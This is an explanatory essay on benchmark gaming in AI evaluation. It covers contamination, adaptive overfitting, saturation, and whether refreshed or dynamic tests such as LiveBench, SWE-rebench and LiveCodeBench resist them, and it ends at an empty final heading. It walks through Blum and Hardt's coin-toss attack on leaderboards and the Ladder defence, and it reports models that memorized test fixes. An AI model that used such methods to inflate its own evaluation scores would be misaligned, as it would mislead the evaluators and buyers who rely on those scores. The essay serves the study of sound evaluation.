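# Do dynamic and open-ended tests of AI resist benchmark gaming?

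## What benchmark gaming is, and how a changing test is supposed to stop it

An AI benchmark is a standard test that researchers give to many models to compare them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for language models and divides each into a phenomenon the designers want to measure, a task that stands in for it, and a metric that turns the answers into a number. One of its examples is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, where the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering the problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the key. Nobody can observe reasoning directly, so how useful the score is depends on how well the task represents reasoning, which is called construct validity.

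Scoring is mostly routine. Software called a harness sends the model each question and collects the reply. One rule determines whether the reply matches the answer key, and another averages the results into a single score. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81% use exact matching at least in part. In longer tasks, the harness also gives the model observations, stores its memory and carries out its actions. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) point out in *Benchmark Contamination* that the score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, though leaderboards usually publish only the model's name and the score.

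Companies care about that number because it helps them attract investors and customers. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes chief executives telling shareholders their companies' results on MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. The top of a leaderboard brings attention and investment, according to *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* by Truong, Wang and colleagues, and *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that it also influences purchasing decisions. As an example of where this pressure can lead, *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who told an interviewer that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" because the team used different models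 for different benchmarks.

### Gaming, contamination, overfitting and saturation

Benchmark gaming means raising a test score, intentionally or not, without a matching gain in the ability the test is supposed to measure. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for strategic actions that move a particular model up a leaderboard. But intent is hard to establish from outside, and accidental inflation misleads a buyer just as much.

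Benchmark gaming can happen even when no question has leaked. For example, a developer might notice that the longest option is usually correct on a test of 200 multiple-choice questions in school chemistry, and train its model to prefer long options. The model's score would rise without any improvement in its chemistry.

One common form of benchmark gaming is contamination, in which test questions or answers reach a model before or during the test. For example, a teacher might post the 200 chemistry questions and their answers on a class website, where a web crawler could copy the page and the next model could train on it. Angulo and colleagues compare the result to two students who both score 92%, one by reasoning and the other by using the answer key.

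Their main point is that keeping the questions secret prevents only one of several kinds of leak. A model may have read the published case report behind a secret question, or trained on data from after the event it is supposed to predict. It may also find the answer during the test, on the web or in files the organizers left in the test environment. Angulo and colleagues extend the word "contamination" to a model that has practiced on many similar questions and learned the pattern without seeing the test questions themselves. Under the definition above, that last case is gaming without contamination, and it is the hardest to rule out.

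Adaptive overfitting means fitting a model or system to one test set by repeatedly using its scores to choose what to change. It can happen even if no questions leak. Suppose the chemistry questions stay secret and the developer sees only a score. The developer tries a hundred small changes to the model's instructions, none of which makes any real difference, and keeps the version that scores highest. If every version has a 70% chance of getting each question right, luck alone typically moves a score on 200 questions by about 3 points in either direction, and the best of a hundred independent scores will be near 78%. The extra 8 points would disappear on 200 new questions.

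Teams in machine learning competitions have long been able to submit again and again to a public leaderboard computed on a fixed test set they cannot see, a practice that Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes. Developers can now use benchmark examples to search automatically for the best prompt or program around a model. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) observes that the examples then no longer serve only to measure performance.

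How much damage this does in practice is less clear. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) study developers who see scores on several criteria at once. They prove that, in the worst case, the test set needed to estimate the best score reliably grows exponentially with the number of criteria, up to the square root of the number of models tried. At that limit, testing a hundred times as many models requires a test set ten times as large. Their deliberate attacks on language model benchmarks produced large gaps between scores on reused and fresh test data, and often put the wrong model first. They leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem.

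A test is saturated when the leading models score so close together, usually near the top of the scale, that it no longer separates them. If the five best models score between 94% and 96% on the chemistry test, it has probably saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap (roughly, the gap that chance alone would produce). The index runs from 0, when the leaders are clearly apart, to 1, when the test can't distinguish them.

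The chemistry test's index is 0.94, but that figure depends on a judgment call. To keep very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replace each test's number of questions with its square root, so 200 questions count as about 14. Counting all 200 lowers the index to 0.43. Their finding that 29 of 60 benchmarks show high or very high saturation depends on the same choice.

Saturation through real progress is not gaming. If the leading models all score about 95% because they know school chemistry, the test has served its purpose. Akhtar and colleagues also note that, on a valid test, scores that converge near the maximum may simply mean that models have mastered the task.

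Developers can game a test before it saturates. Suppose a model can honestly answer 40% of the 200 chemistry questions and has memorized the answers to 30 of those it would otherwise miss, so it scores 55%. That leaves 45 points of headroom, and the models on the leaderboard are still well spread out, but their order is wrong. Gordienko and colleagues calculated what it would take to exploit a real leaderboard this way, using BIG-Bench Hard, a suite of 24 tasks with results for 4,507 models. If training on a task's own data lifts a model to the top of that task, the median model would need to train on 13 of the 24 tasks to rank first by average score.

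### Five ways to change a test

The obvious defense is a private test set, which the organizers withhold from developers. This helps against direct leaks, but an evaluator who tests a commercial model usually has to send the questions through the company's own interface. Truong and colleagues note that the company can log them there, so the set is only semi-private. Developers can also still tune their models against the scores. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and demoting the old one after each round of a competition, which is a simple form of changing test.

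A dynamic benchmark changes its questions, opponents, judges or environments over time. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents this as a starting dataset D and a transformation T, so that a model tested at time t faces the dataset T_t(D). The formula suits tests that have an answer key but fits contests between models less well. Designers have tried both kinds of test.

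Newly dated questions are meant to prevent contamination by using material that appeared after a model's training cutoff, the date after which no data entered its training. LiveBench, which draws on recent math competitions, papers and news, replaces about a sixth of its questions each month, according to *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026). Forecasting tests ask about events that have not happened yet, so there is no answer to leak.

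A generator is a program that produces new test questions or environments on demand, for instance by putting new names and numbers into a template. Memorized answers should not help with generated questions, and because each round can use a new batch, developers should have no fixed set to overfit to.

To counter saturation, designers can choose questions based on how current models perform on them. In adversarial collection, they keep the questions that a current model gets wrong. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, instead search for questions that a given model answers correctly about half the time. A question that a model always gets right or always gets wrong reveals little about the limit of its ability.

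Some tests replace the fixed answer key with live judges or opponents. People vote for the better of two replies, or models play each other, and a leaderboard called an arena converts the wins and losses into ratings that predict how often one entrant beats another. This design is again mainly meant to prevent saturation, since a rating has no maximum. Murphy (2026) argues in *Agent Island* that a new model can always outperform the current leader in a winner-take-all game, and that opponents who adapt leave less to memorize than a fixed list of tasks.

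Unfamiliar interactive worlds are meant to stop models from benefiting from practice on similar material. The model enters a small game without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation built such games for *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) after concluding that leading models had probably trained on very large numbers of puzzles like those in its earlier tests, which weakened those tests even though they included private puzzle sets.

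### The case for dynamic tests

Rossiello and Subramaniam (2026) make the general argument most firmly in *Static Benchmarks Are Broken*. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K fall sharply when an evaluator reorders the answers, rephrases the question or adds a distracting detail, though none of these changes should affect a model that understood the question. Rossiello and Subramaniam attribute this fragility to using a fixed test on models trained on much of the web, a problem that careful question writing cannot fix. Generating questions at the moment of testing prevents specific questions from leaking beforehand. They therefore conclude that the remaining weaknesses of dynamic evaluation are "tractable" while those of static evaluation are "structural".

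A fixed test can only become more exposed over time, as training corpora grow, developers see more scores, and other people write about the questions. This supports the case for changing tests. Akhtar and colleagues found that a benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation, and that private benchmarks resisted it no better than public ones. But the simple trend with age was not statistically significant, and only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so both results are weaker than they sound. Akhtar and colleagues still recommend refreshing benchmarks regularly.

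Truong and colleagues also make an argument about incentives, drawn from economic theory. A developer who knows the test can focus on preparing for it. If the questions are hidden and change between runs, the same model may get a different score each time, and preparing for particular questions becomes a poor use of effort. In one of the economic models they discuss, some randomness is necessary for the best balance between accurate evaluation and the cost of manipulation. They concede that an open test can be better under other assumptions, notably when developers respond to a known test by really improving their models.

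The last argument for tests that change is that people are running short of problems hard enough to tell the best models apart. *MathDuels* (2026) therefore has models write mathematics problems for one another, so that the problems get harder as stronger models enter. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, call games "evergreen benchmarks" for a similar reason, and add that a win or a loss does not depend on a judge's taste.

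All this makes a good case that changing a test weakens the link between old questions and new scores. But things other than ability may still raise the score. For example, if a designer changes only the numbers in a template, developers can still tune a model to the template itself.

### What evidence would settle it

One way to check for benchmark gaming is to test a model on questions it could not have seen in training. Truong and colleagues cite an early case from 2023, in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming problems from the competition site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones. The sample is small, and GPT-4 may have done better on the older problems because it had seen them in training or because they were easier. Chen and colleagues warn that new questions may be harder, so a fair comparison has to hold difficulty steady.

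For predicting performance elsewhere, the order of the models matters more than their scores. The Max Planck essay reports that rankings on ImageNet, the dominant image recognition test of the 2010s, carried over well to other datasets even though the accuracy figures did not. Rankings of language models are less dependable, since a worse model may rank higher because it "crammed better for the test". *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for this effect by comparing models' ability on benchmarks their developers had supposedly optimized for with their ability on others. The difference was 0.12 units, or between two and three months of progress at the rate the study estimates, and not much more than random groupings of benchmarks produced. This is an average, so a few models' scores could still be badly inflated.

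A test with no maximum score may still stop separating the best models over time. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) points out that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium has the same expected payoff. Once all the leading models play close to equilibrium, none can pull ahead. Progress can also stall after a few rounds of adversarial collection, according to a proof the Max Planck group reports in *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

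Changing a test can create new ways to raise the score. Human voters tend to favor long and flattering replies, as Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues note, so a developer can gain votes by making its model's replies longer and more flattering. If the program that generates the questions is public, developers can use it to produce unlimited practice material. And a model that can search the web during the test can look up any answer that somebody has posted, even if the question was written after the model's training cutoff.

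## How much fixed tests are gamed

Changing tests take more work to run than fixed ones, and they are worth the extra work only if gaming seriously distorts results on fixed tests. In theory, an entrant who knows nothing about a subject can climb a leaderboard just by submitting often enough, but researchers who re-examined popular image recognition tests and old competitions found much less distortion than the theory allows. Contamination has made the distortion worse for language models.

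### Raising a score with coin tosses

Picking the best of many versions, as the developer did in the chemistry example, is a fairly weak way to exploit a leaderboard. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a stronger one. They had in mind competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants submit lists of answers and see a score after each submission. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes/no questions and the entrant doesn't read any of them. A slightly improved version of the attack has three steps:

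1. Fill in 1,000 answer sheets by tossing a coin for every answer, and submit each one to learn its score.
2. Flip every answer on any sheet that scored below half, so that 49.4% becomes 50.6%.
3. For each question, give the answer that most of the 1,000 sheets now contain, and submit the result.

A random sheet scores 50% on average, and luck typically moves its score by half a percentage point. After the flipping, no sheet is below 50%, and the average is about 50.4%. On any one question, about 504 of the 1,000 sheets should have the right answer. Chance moves that count by about 16 in either direction, so choosing the majority answer to each of the 10,000 questions gives a score of about 60%.

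With k sheets and n questions, the gain is roughly √(k/n)/π when k is much smaller than n. Blum and Hardt's original version discards the low-scoring sheets instead of flipping them, which would give about 57% here. Choosing the best of the 1,000 sheets would give less than 52%.

The extra 10 points disappear on a fresh set of questions. The scores gave information only about the answers to these 10,000 questions, so a majority vote of coin tosses on new questions is right half the time. Blum and Hardt confirmed this in a simulation with 12,000 answers, of which only 4,000 counted toward the public score. The public score climbed steadily, while the score on the other 8,000 stayed close to 50%.

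The attack works because the leaderboard reveals small, accidental differences between sheets. Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, hides them. The organizer chooses a step size η, say one percentage point. If a submission beats the entrant's best posted score by more than η, the leaderboard posts the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise, it shows the previous best score again.

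If the posted score changes only when a submission beats it by at least one point, it can rise only about a hundred times, however many sheets the entrant submits. From any other submission, the entrant learns only that it was not a clear improvement. Blum and Hardt use this to prove that, for a suitable minimum improvement η, the posted score will very probably stay within a constant multiple of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true score of the entrant's best submission so far, whatever the entrant's strategy. Here k is the number of submissions, n is the number of test questions, and the true score is the score on an unlimited supply of similar questions.

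For 10,000 questions and 1,000 sheets, that expression is about 0.12, or 12 points, which is no better than the 10 points the attack gains. The Ladder's benefit appears with more submissions. With 10,000 sheets, the majority vote would reach about 79% on an ordinary leaderboard, while the Ladder's expression would hardly change. The Ladder also did better in the simulation than its guarantee. Even against an attack adapted to it, the posted score was off by no more than the score of the highest-scoring random sheet would be.

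*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) later improved the guarantee with a randomized version whose error shrinks like 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3). Neither result covers an entrant with many accounts, each of which gets its own ladder. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Entering many private versions of a model in an arena exploits a similar weakness.

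### Why older tests held up

ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labeled images, were obvious places to look for adaptive overfitting because researchers had tuned image classifiers against the same test images for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original procedures as closely as they could, using the same image sources and labeling instructions, to build new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

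Every model did worse on the new images. Scores fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model went from 83% to 72%, and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. But the order of the models hardly changed, and the better models generally lost less. On ImageNet, a model's new score was close to 1.11 times its old score, minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. On CIFAR-10, it corresponded to about 1.7 points. If a decade of overfitting had caused the drop, the later, higher-scoring models should have lost more, because researchers had arrived at them after more rounds of tuning on the old images.

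Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. To see how much the choice of images mattered, they built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs, all correctly labeled. The versions differed in how often labelers had picked each image as an example of its category. Compared with the original test, average scores were 2 points higher on the version with the most frequently picked images and 12 points lower on the version that best matched the original in how often labelers picked its images.

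A drop on new questions isn't enough to prove gaming, because small decisions about which questions to include can move scores by more than ten points. But the experiment doesn't fully explain the drop, because scores still fell by 12 points on the matched version, even though labelers picked its images about as often as the original ones (73% of the time, against 71%). Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that overfitting could have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which their method would not detect.

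Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner comparison. Kaggle splits each test set at random into two parts. During the competition, entrants see their scores on the public part, and at the end Kaggle ranks them on the private part. Because the split is random, neither part should be harder, so consistently higher public scores suggest overfitting.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared the two scores in 120 competitions. In the 34 that used plain accuracy, the scores agreed closely overall in all but one, and that competition's organizers confirmed that its split was not properly random. Among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the gaps were typically under one point. Two competitions had larger gaps, but one had only 90 public test items and the other took all its data from seven people.

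Some overfitting probably occurred, since most of the competitions examined in detail had more large gaps between public and private scores than chance would produce. But it was far less than an attacker could cause. The busiest of the 34 competitions received 35,247 submissions on a public set of 249,344 items. A single attacker with that many submissions could have gained about 12 points on a yes/no test of the same size. In the actual competition, public and private scores stayed almost equal even among the top submissions.

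Several things may explain why gaming was so much milder in practice than in theory. Most entrants were trying to build a better model, not to reconstruct the answer key. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats their last one are in effect already following the Ladder. Recht and colleagues suggest that the models people train may be too similar for the choice among them to matter much. According to research reviewed in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), a test with many possible answers per question is harder for an attacker to exploit than a yes/no test.

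*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) concludes from the same two studies that overfitting was, surprisingly, not the main problem in machine learning evaluation. That conclusion covers models trained on a fixed dataset separate from the test. Language models trained on much of the web don't have this separation between training and test data.

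### The school-math test, rebuilt

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built a new test to match GSM8K, a collection of school-math problems, as Recht and colleagues had done for ImageNet. They paid people to write problems in the same style, without help from a language model, and kept 1,205 of them for the new test, called GSM1k.

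They also did more to show that the new problems were no harder. People picked out the one new problem in a group of five 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, test-takers solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two older language models, trained on data from before GSM8K existed, scored about the same on both tests.

Some models still scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size, while the leading Gemini, GPT and Claude models did about equally well on both tests. On ImageNet, every model's score had fallen but the ranking had held. On GSM8K the drop depended on the developer, so a buyer comparing two models with the same score could be misled about which was better at math.

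Leaked questions explain part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted the text of the GSM8K test, since models usually predict text better if they have trained on it. Models that predicted it better tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was only 0.36.

Individual models show why it wasn't higher. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest gaps, yet it didn't assign the test text an especially high probability. Its developers had trained it with feedback on each step of its reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the feedback carried information about the correct solutions. They also suggest that some developers collected practice problems similar to GSM8K, or released whichever version of a model scored highest on it, either of which would game the test without any leak. By contrast, a few GSM8K problems had slipped into the Llemma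 models' training data, but these models scored almost as well on the new test.

The leading models' results are weak evidence that their training data was free of test questions. By mid-2024 the best of them scored above 95% on GSM8K, so leaked answers could have helped only with the few problems they would otherwise have missed. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that these models could solve the problems without leaked answers than that their developers had kept the test out of the training data. They note that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and that the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even the models with large gaps could solve problems they had not seen. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

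### Sixty benchmarks compared

Rebuilding a test takes a lot of work, and few benchmarks have a matched copy like GSM1k. Akhtar and colleagues compared saturation across 60 text benchmarks to look for broader patterns. They began with 190 benchmarks from 61 reports by major developers, kept mainly those that appeared in at least five reports and had up-to-date leaderboards, then added others to cover neglected types. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, including its age, its size, who wrote its questions and whether the answers were public.

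The 29 highly saturated benchmarks made up 48% of the total. The share rose from 43% among benchmarks less than two years old to 55% among those more than five years old, though this difference may be due to chance. Akhtar and colleagues think developers gradually tune their models to a test that stays the same. But older tests may just be easier for current models, because their designers wrote them for weaker ones. If tuning were the main cause, the most popular tests should saturate fastest, but neither a benchmark's citations nor its appearances in developers' reports clearly predicted saturation once Akhtar and colleagues accounted for age.

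Tests written by experts held up better than crowdsourced tests of similar age. The expert-written tests include BIG-Bench Hard and ARC-AGI, the puzzle series that preceded the games in ARC-AGI-3. Experts may write questions that are harder or have fewer superficial patterns for a model to exploit. The comparison is rough, since the crowdsourced tests were older on average and many leaderboards leave out the newest models.

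In slides for a 2026 conference, Akhtar and colleagues list private test sets among the "myths" about preventing saturation and write that such sets have "no protective effect" once developers know what the questions are like. Four private benchmarks are too few to support such a strong claim. Even if secrecy had worked perfectly and none of the four had been saturated, the result would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level, because four benchmarks picked at random from the 60 would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time.

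Saturation is also the wrong measure of whether secrecy prevents gaming, since a private test that never leaks will still saturate once the leading models can answer nearly all its questions. Researchers would have to compare each model's scores on public and private questions of equal difficulty, as Roelofs and colleagues did with Kaggle.

New questions don't guarantee that a test will keep separating the best models either. LiveBench, which regularly replaces some of its questions, had an index of 0.99, among the highest in the study, although its leading models scored only about 79%, with just over a point between them. Replacing old questions with new ones of similar difficulty doesn't spread such models out.

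### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

The most prominent fixed test to be withdrawn recently is SWE-bench Verified, which measures whether models can fix real software bugs. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the bug and the unrepaired code, and it passes if its repair satisfies automated checks that it can't see. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after software engineers had filtered out problems with unclear descriptions or unfair checks.

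By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. On February 23, OpenAI said it would stop reporting scores on the test and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

One issue was that the problems had leaked. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over as many as 15 turns per problem to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the problem description for at least some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so given only a problem's identification number. OpenAI did not estimate how many points this memorization added to any model's score.

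The other reason was that many of the automated checks were faulty. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some checks accepted only one way of writing the fix, for example by requiring a function name that the description never mentioned. Others tested for features that the description hadn't asked for.

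That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the test. If a model can't pass those without inside knowledge, the highest honest score is about 84%, and the leading models had already reached 81%. Near that limit, the two faults make each other worse, because a model that remembers the original fix can satisfy a check that would reject other correct solutions. OpenAI saw signs of this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its staff had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the checks required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software.

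New questions can reduce memorization, at least for a while. OpenAI recommended moving to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer test on which it had found fewer and milder signs of memorization. Two months later, OpenAI warned in its announcement of GPT-5.5 that laboratories had found evidence of memorization on SWE-Bench Pro too (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*).

The new questions had faulty checks too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public problems in SWE-Bench Pro and estimates that about 30% are broken. The best models' scores on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Like its predecessor, SWE-Bench Pro takes its checks from real software projects, where programmers wrote them to test one particular change, so they can reject other correct solutions. Some checks were also too lenient and let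 incomplete repairs pass. OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-Bench Pro on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual problems in either audit, so outsiders can't recalculate scores on the sound problems alone.

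## Test sets refreshed with new questions

After OpenAI moved from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro, signs of memorization returned within months. Maintainers of a refreshed test make such replacements routine by regularly adding questions dated after the latest models' training cutoffs and dropping the old ones. This protects well against memorized answers, provided the questions really are new and the maintainers keep replacing them. But it makes scores hard to compare over time, because the questions change along with the models.

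### How a refreshed test works

SWE-rebench asks models to fix real bugs in open-source Python projects, as SWE-bench Verified did, but its problems come from a largely automatic process that can run again every month. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, describe the process, which has roughly six steps:

1. Download bug reports from the code-sharing site GitHub, along with their dates and the code changes that fixed them. The first run started with about 450,000 changes from more than 30,000 projects.
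2. Keep only changes that fix a single reported problem, affect at most 15 files and include automated checks. About 153,400 remained.
3. Have a language model work out how to install each project. This succeeded for at least one problem in 31% of the projects.
4. Run the checks on the code before and after the original fix. Discard the problem unless at least one check fails before the fix and all of them pass after it.
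5. Give every model the problems from a chosen period, with the same simple harness and the same instructions.
6. Move the period forward, so that older problems no longer count toward the ranking.

The first run produced 21,336 usable problems, but the monthly batches are far smaller. The project's February 2026 leaderboard (SWE-rebench, 2026) uses 57 new problems, with five attempts at each.

Quality control is the hardest part to automate. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a language model to imitate the verdicts of the engineers who had filtered SWE-bench Verified. The model was right about whether a problem's checks were fair in 67% of cases, compared with 56% for always giving the more common verdict. It was right about whether the description was clear in 79% of cases, which is no better than always giving the more common verdict.

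New problems can have the same faults that OpenAI found in the old ones. In February 2026, the maintainers of SWE-rebench started giving models, for some problems, the function names that the checks call, so that a valid fix would not fail for using different names.

Other refreshed tests collect questions that someone else has already checked. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) takes programming problems from contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, where thousands of people have tried to solve them. Each problem keeps its contest date. A model passes if its program gives the right output on a set of hidden test cases, about 17 per problem on average. Jain and colleagues leave out problems that have images, have several correct answers or are too hard for any current model.

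*MathArena* (2025) does something similar with mathematics competitions, including some that ask for a full proof. *LiveBench* covers a wider range, from math and coding to language and data analysis, but uses only questions with an objectively correct answer, so it needs no human or AI judges.

Uncheatable Eval has no questions at all. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, measure how well a model predicts newly published text. A language model reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. The better it predicts the real text, the fewer bits a computer needs to store that text with the model's help. A token that the model gave a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a token that it gave 1/8 takes three. For a text with tokens x₁ to x_T, the total is

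B = −Σ log₂ p(x_t | the tokens before x_t).

Tan and colleagues divide this by the text's original size in bits to get a compression rate. A rate of 6% means the text shrinks to 6% of its original size, so lower is better. In July 2026 they tested 80 models on 7,000 samples of new text in 14 categories, including news, fiction, physics papers and Python code.

It is less certain that predicting text well amounts to being capable. Across the 80 models, those that compressed scientific papers and code to a smaller size tended to score higher on MMLU, the college-level multiple-choice test (correlation −0.88). But the models ranged from about half a billion to 36 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and size accounted for 92% of the variation in overall compression. Larger models tend to do better on both measures, so the correlation is weak evidence that compression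 can show which of two models of the same size is more capable.

### Which refreshed tests still separate the leading models

LiveCodeBench no longer resists benchmark gaming. On September 1, 2026, *LiveCodeBench* (2026), a leaderboard run by the independent testing company Vals AI, ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first (90.5%), Claude Fable 5 second (89.8%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash third (89.5%). Only about 7 points separated first place from fiftieth. The ranking also no longer made much sense, since GPT-5 Mini, a small model from August 2025, placed above GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

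*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that versions of LiveCodeBench were still separating the best models in 2026. The disagreement probably comes from the data. Hudson uses publicly reported scores, many of them from developers, who may run the test with different settings, while Vals AI runs every model itself. On There's AI For That's *LiveCodeBench*, a list of mostly developer-reported results, the top five models are 10.7 points apart (82.8% to 93.5%). The same five are only 6.8 points apart in Vals AI's results. Some of the separation Hudson found may therefore come from differences in how developers ran the test.

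SWE-rebench separates strong models from weak ones but does not clearly rank the leaders. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 64.4%, while the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 33.3%. The top ten entries were within 5.3 points of each other, a difference of three problems on a 57-problem test.

The leaderboard gives Claude Opus 4.6 a margin of error of 0.66 points, but a margin that small can only reflect variation between repeated attempts at the same problems. With a different set of 57 problems of the same kind, the score would typically change by about 6 points.

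LiveBench's maintainers overhauled it to stop developers from tuning models to its public questions, according to Mordi at the news site Aigazine. Claude Opus 4.5 then led with 76.2, ahead of GPT-5.1 High at 73.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking at 71.9. That ranking is out of date, since Anthropic has released at least four newer Opus models. Akhtar and colleagues counted LiveBench among the most saturated benchmarks in their study.

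Mathematics competitions supply excellent new problems, but only a few at a time. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which evaluators often use, has only 15 questions, so each is worth almost 7 percentage points. *MathArena* also notes that by 2025 models were already close to saturating the 2024 exam. An organizer can switch to harder competitions, but then the scores do not measure quite the same thing.

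On Uncheatable Eval, Gemma-4-31B leads with a compression rate of 6.00%, ahead of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base with 6.24% and Gemma-4-26B-A4B with 6.26%. All three are fairly small open models. The method works only on base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, so it cannot rank the leading commercial assistants.

Even among the models it covers, the ranking depends on how much weight each kind of text gets. Qwen3.5 matches or beats the larger Gemma model on all five kinds of scientific paper, but Gemma leads overall, mostly because of its results on news, fiction and encyclopedia articles.

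### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

Evaluators can also use dated questions to look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. A model that memorized the older answers should do worse on the newer questions.

Jain and colleagues tested models on coding problems published from May 2023 onward. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter coding model, released in September 2023, did far worse on LeetCode problems published after August. Its base version solved about 60% of the problems from May and almost none from September. GPT-4o's LeetCode scores fell for problems published from November 2023, the month of its official training cutoff. Mistral's coding model, Codestral, solved 36.5% of problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones.

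Two other results from the same study make it unlikely that scores fell mainly because the later problems were harder. GPT-4 Turbo had a cutoff of April 2023, so it should not have seen any of the problems, and its scores did not change drastically over the period. If LeetCode had become much harder in September, GPT-4 Turbo's scores should have fallen too. On AtCoder, all the models' scores stayed fairly level. The falls were largely confined to LeetCode, as one would expect if its problems had entered the training data.

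An evaluator can build this kind of check into the calculation by subtracting the change in a model that could not have seen either half:

estimated contamination = (A_before − A_after) − (B_before − B_after).

If model A falls from 60% to 40% and the unexposed model B falls from 55% to 50%, harder questions account for about 5 points of A's fall, leaving 15 unexplained. This estimate is rough, because harder questions may hurt a weak model more than a strong one. It also requires many questions. Jain and colleagues had 235 LeetCode problems covering about a year, or fewer than 20 a month, so chance could easily move a monthly score by 10 points. The fall in the score of DeepSeek's base model was much too large to be due to chance.

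As with the leading models on GSM8K, a steady score doesn't prove that a model hadn't trained on the older problems, because it may have been able to solve them anyway. The Claude 3 models, which had a cutoff of August 2023, showed no clear drop, so they may or may not have trained on those problems.

The comparison is weaker when the old and new questions come from different sources. DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 21.3% on SWE-rebench, according to Paper Notes' *SWE-rebench*, a summary of work by Badertdinov and colleagues. Memorization may explain some of that gap, but less familiar code or more faulty problems could also have lowered the score. The older test draws on 12 projects, and engineers checked its problems, while the first SWE-rebench set drew on 169 projects and relied on automatic checks.

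Few refreshed tests control for difficulty. Chen and colleagues rate five tests that depend on newly dated material and find that only one does anything to keep difficulty stable. LiveCodeBench lets evaluators compare results on problems of similar difficulty, because the contest websites it draws from publish difficulty ratings. But those ratings reflect how hard a problem is for people, and it may be harder or easier for models.

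### How refreshed tests fail

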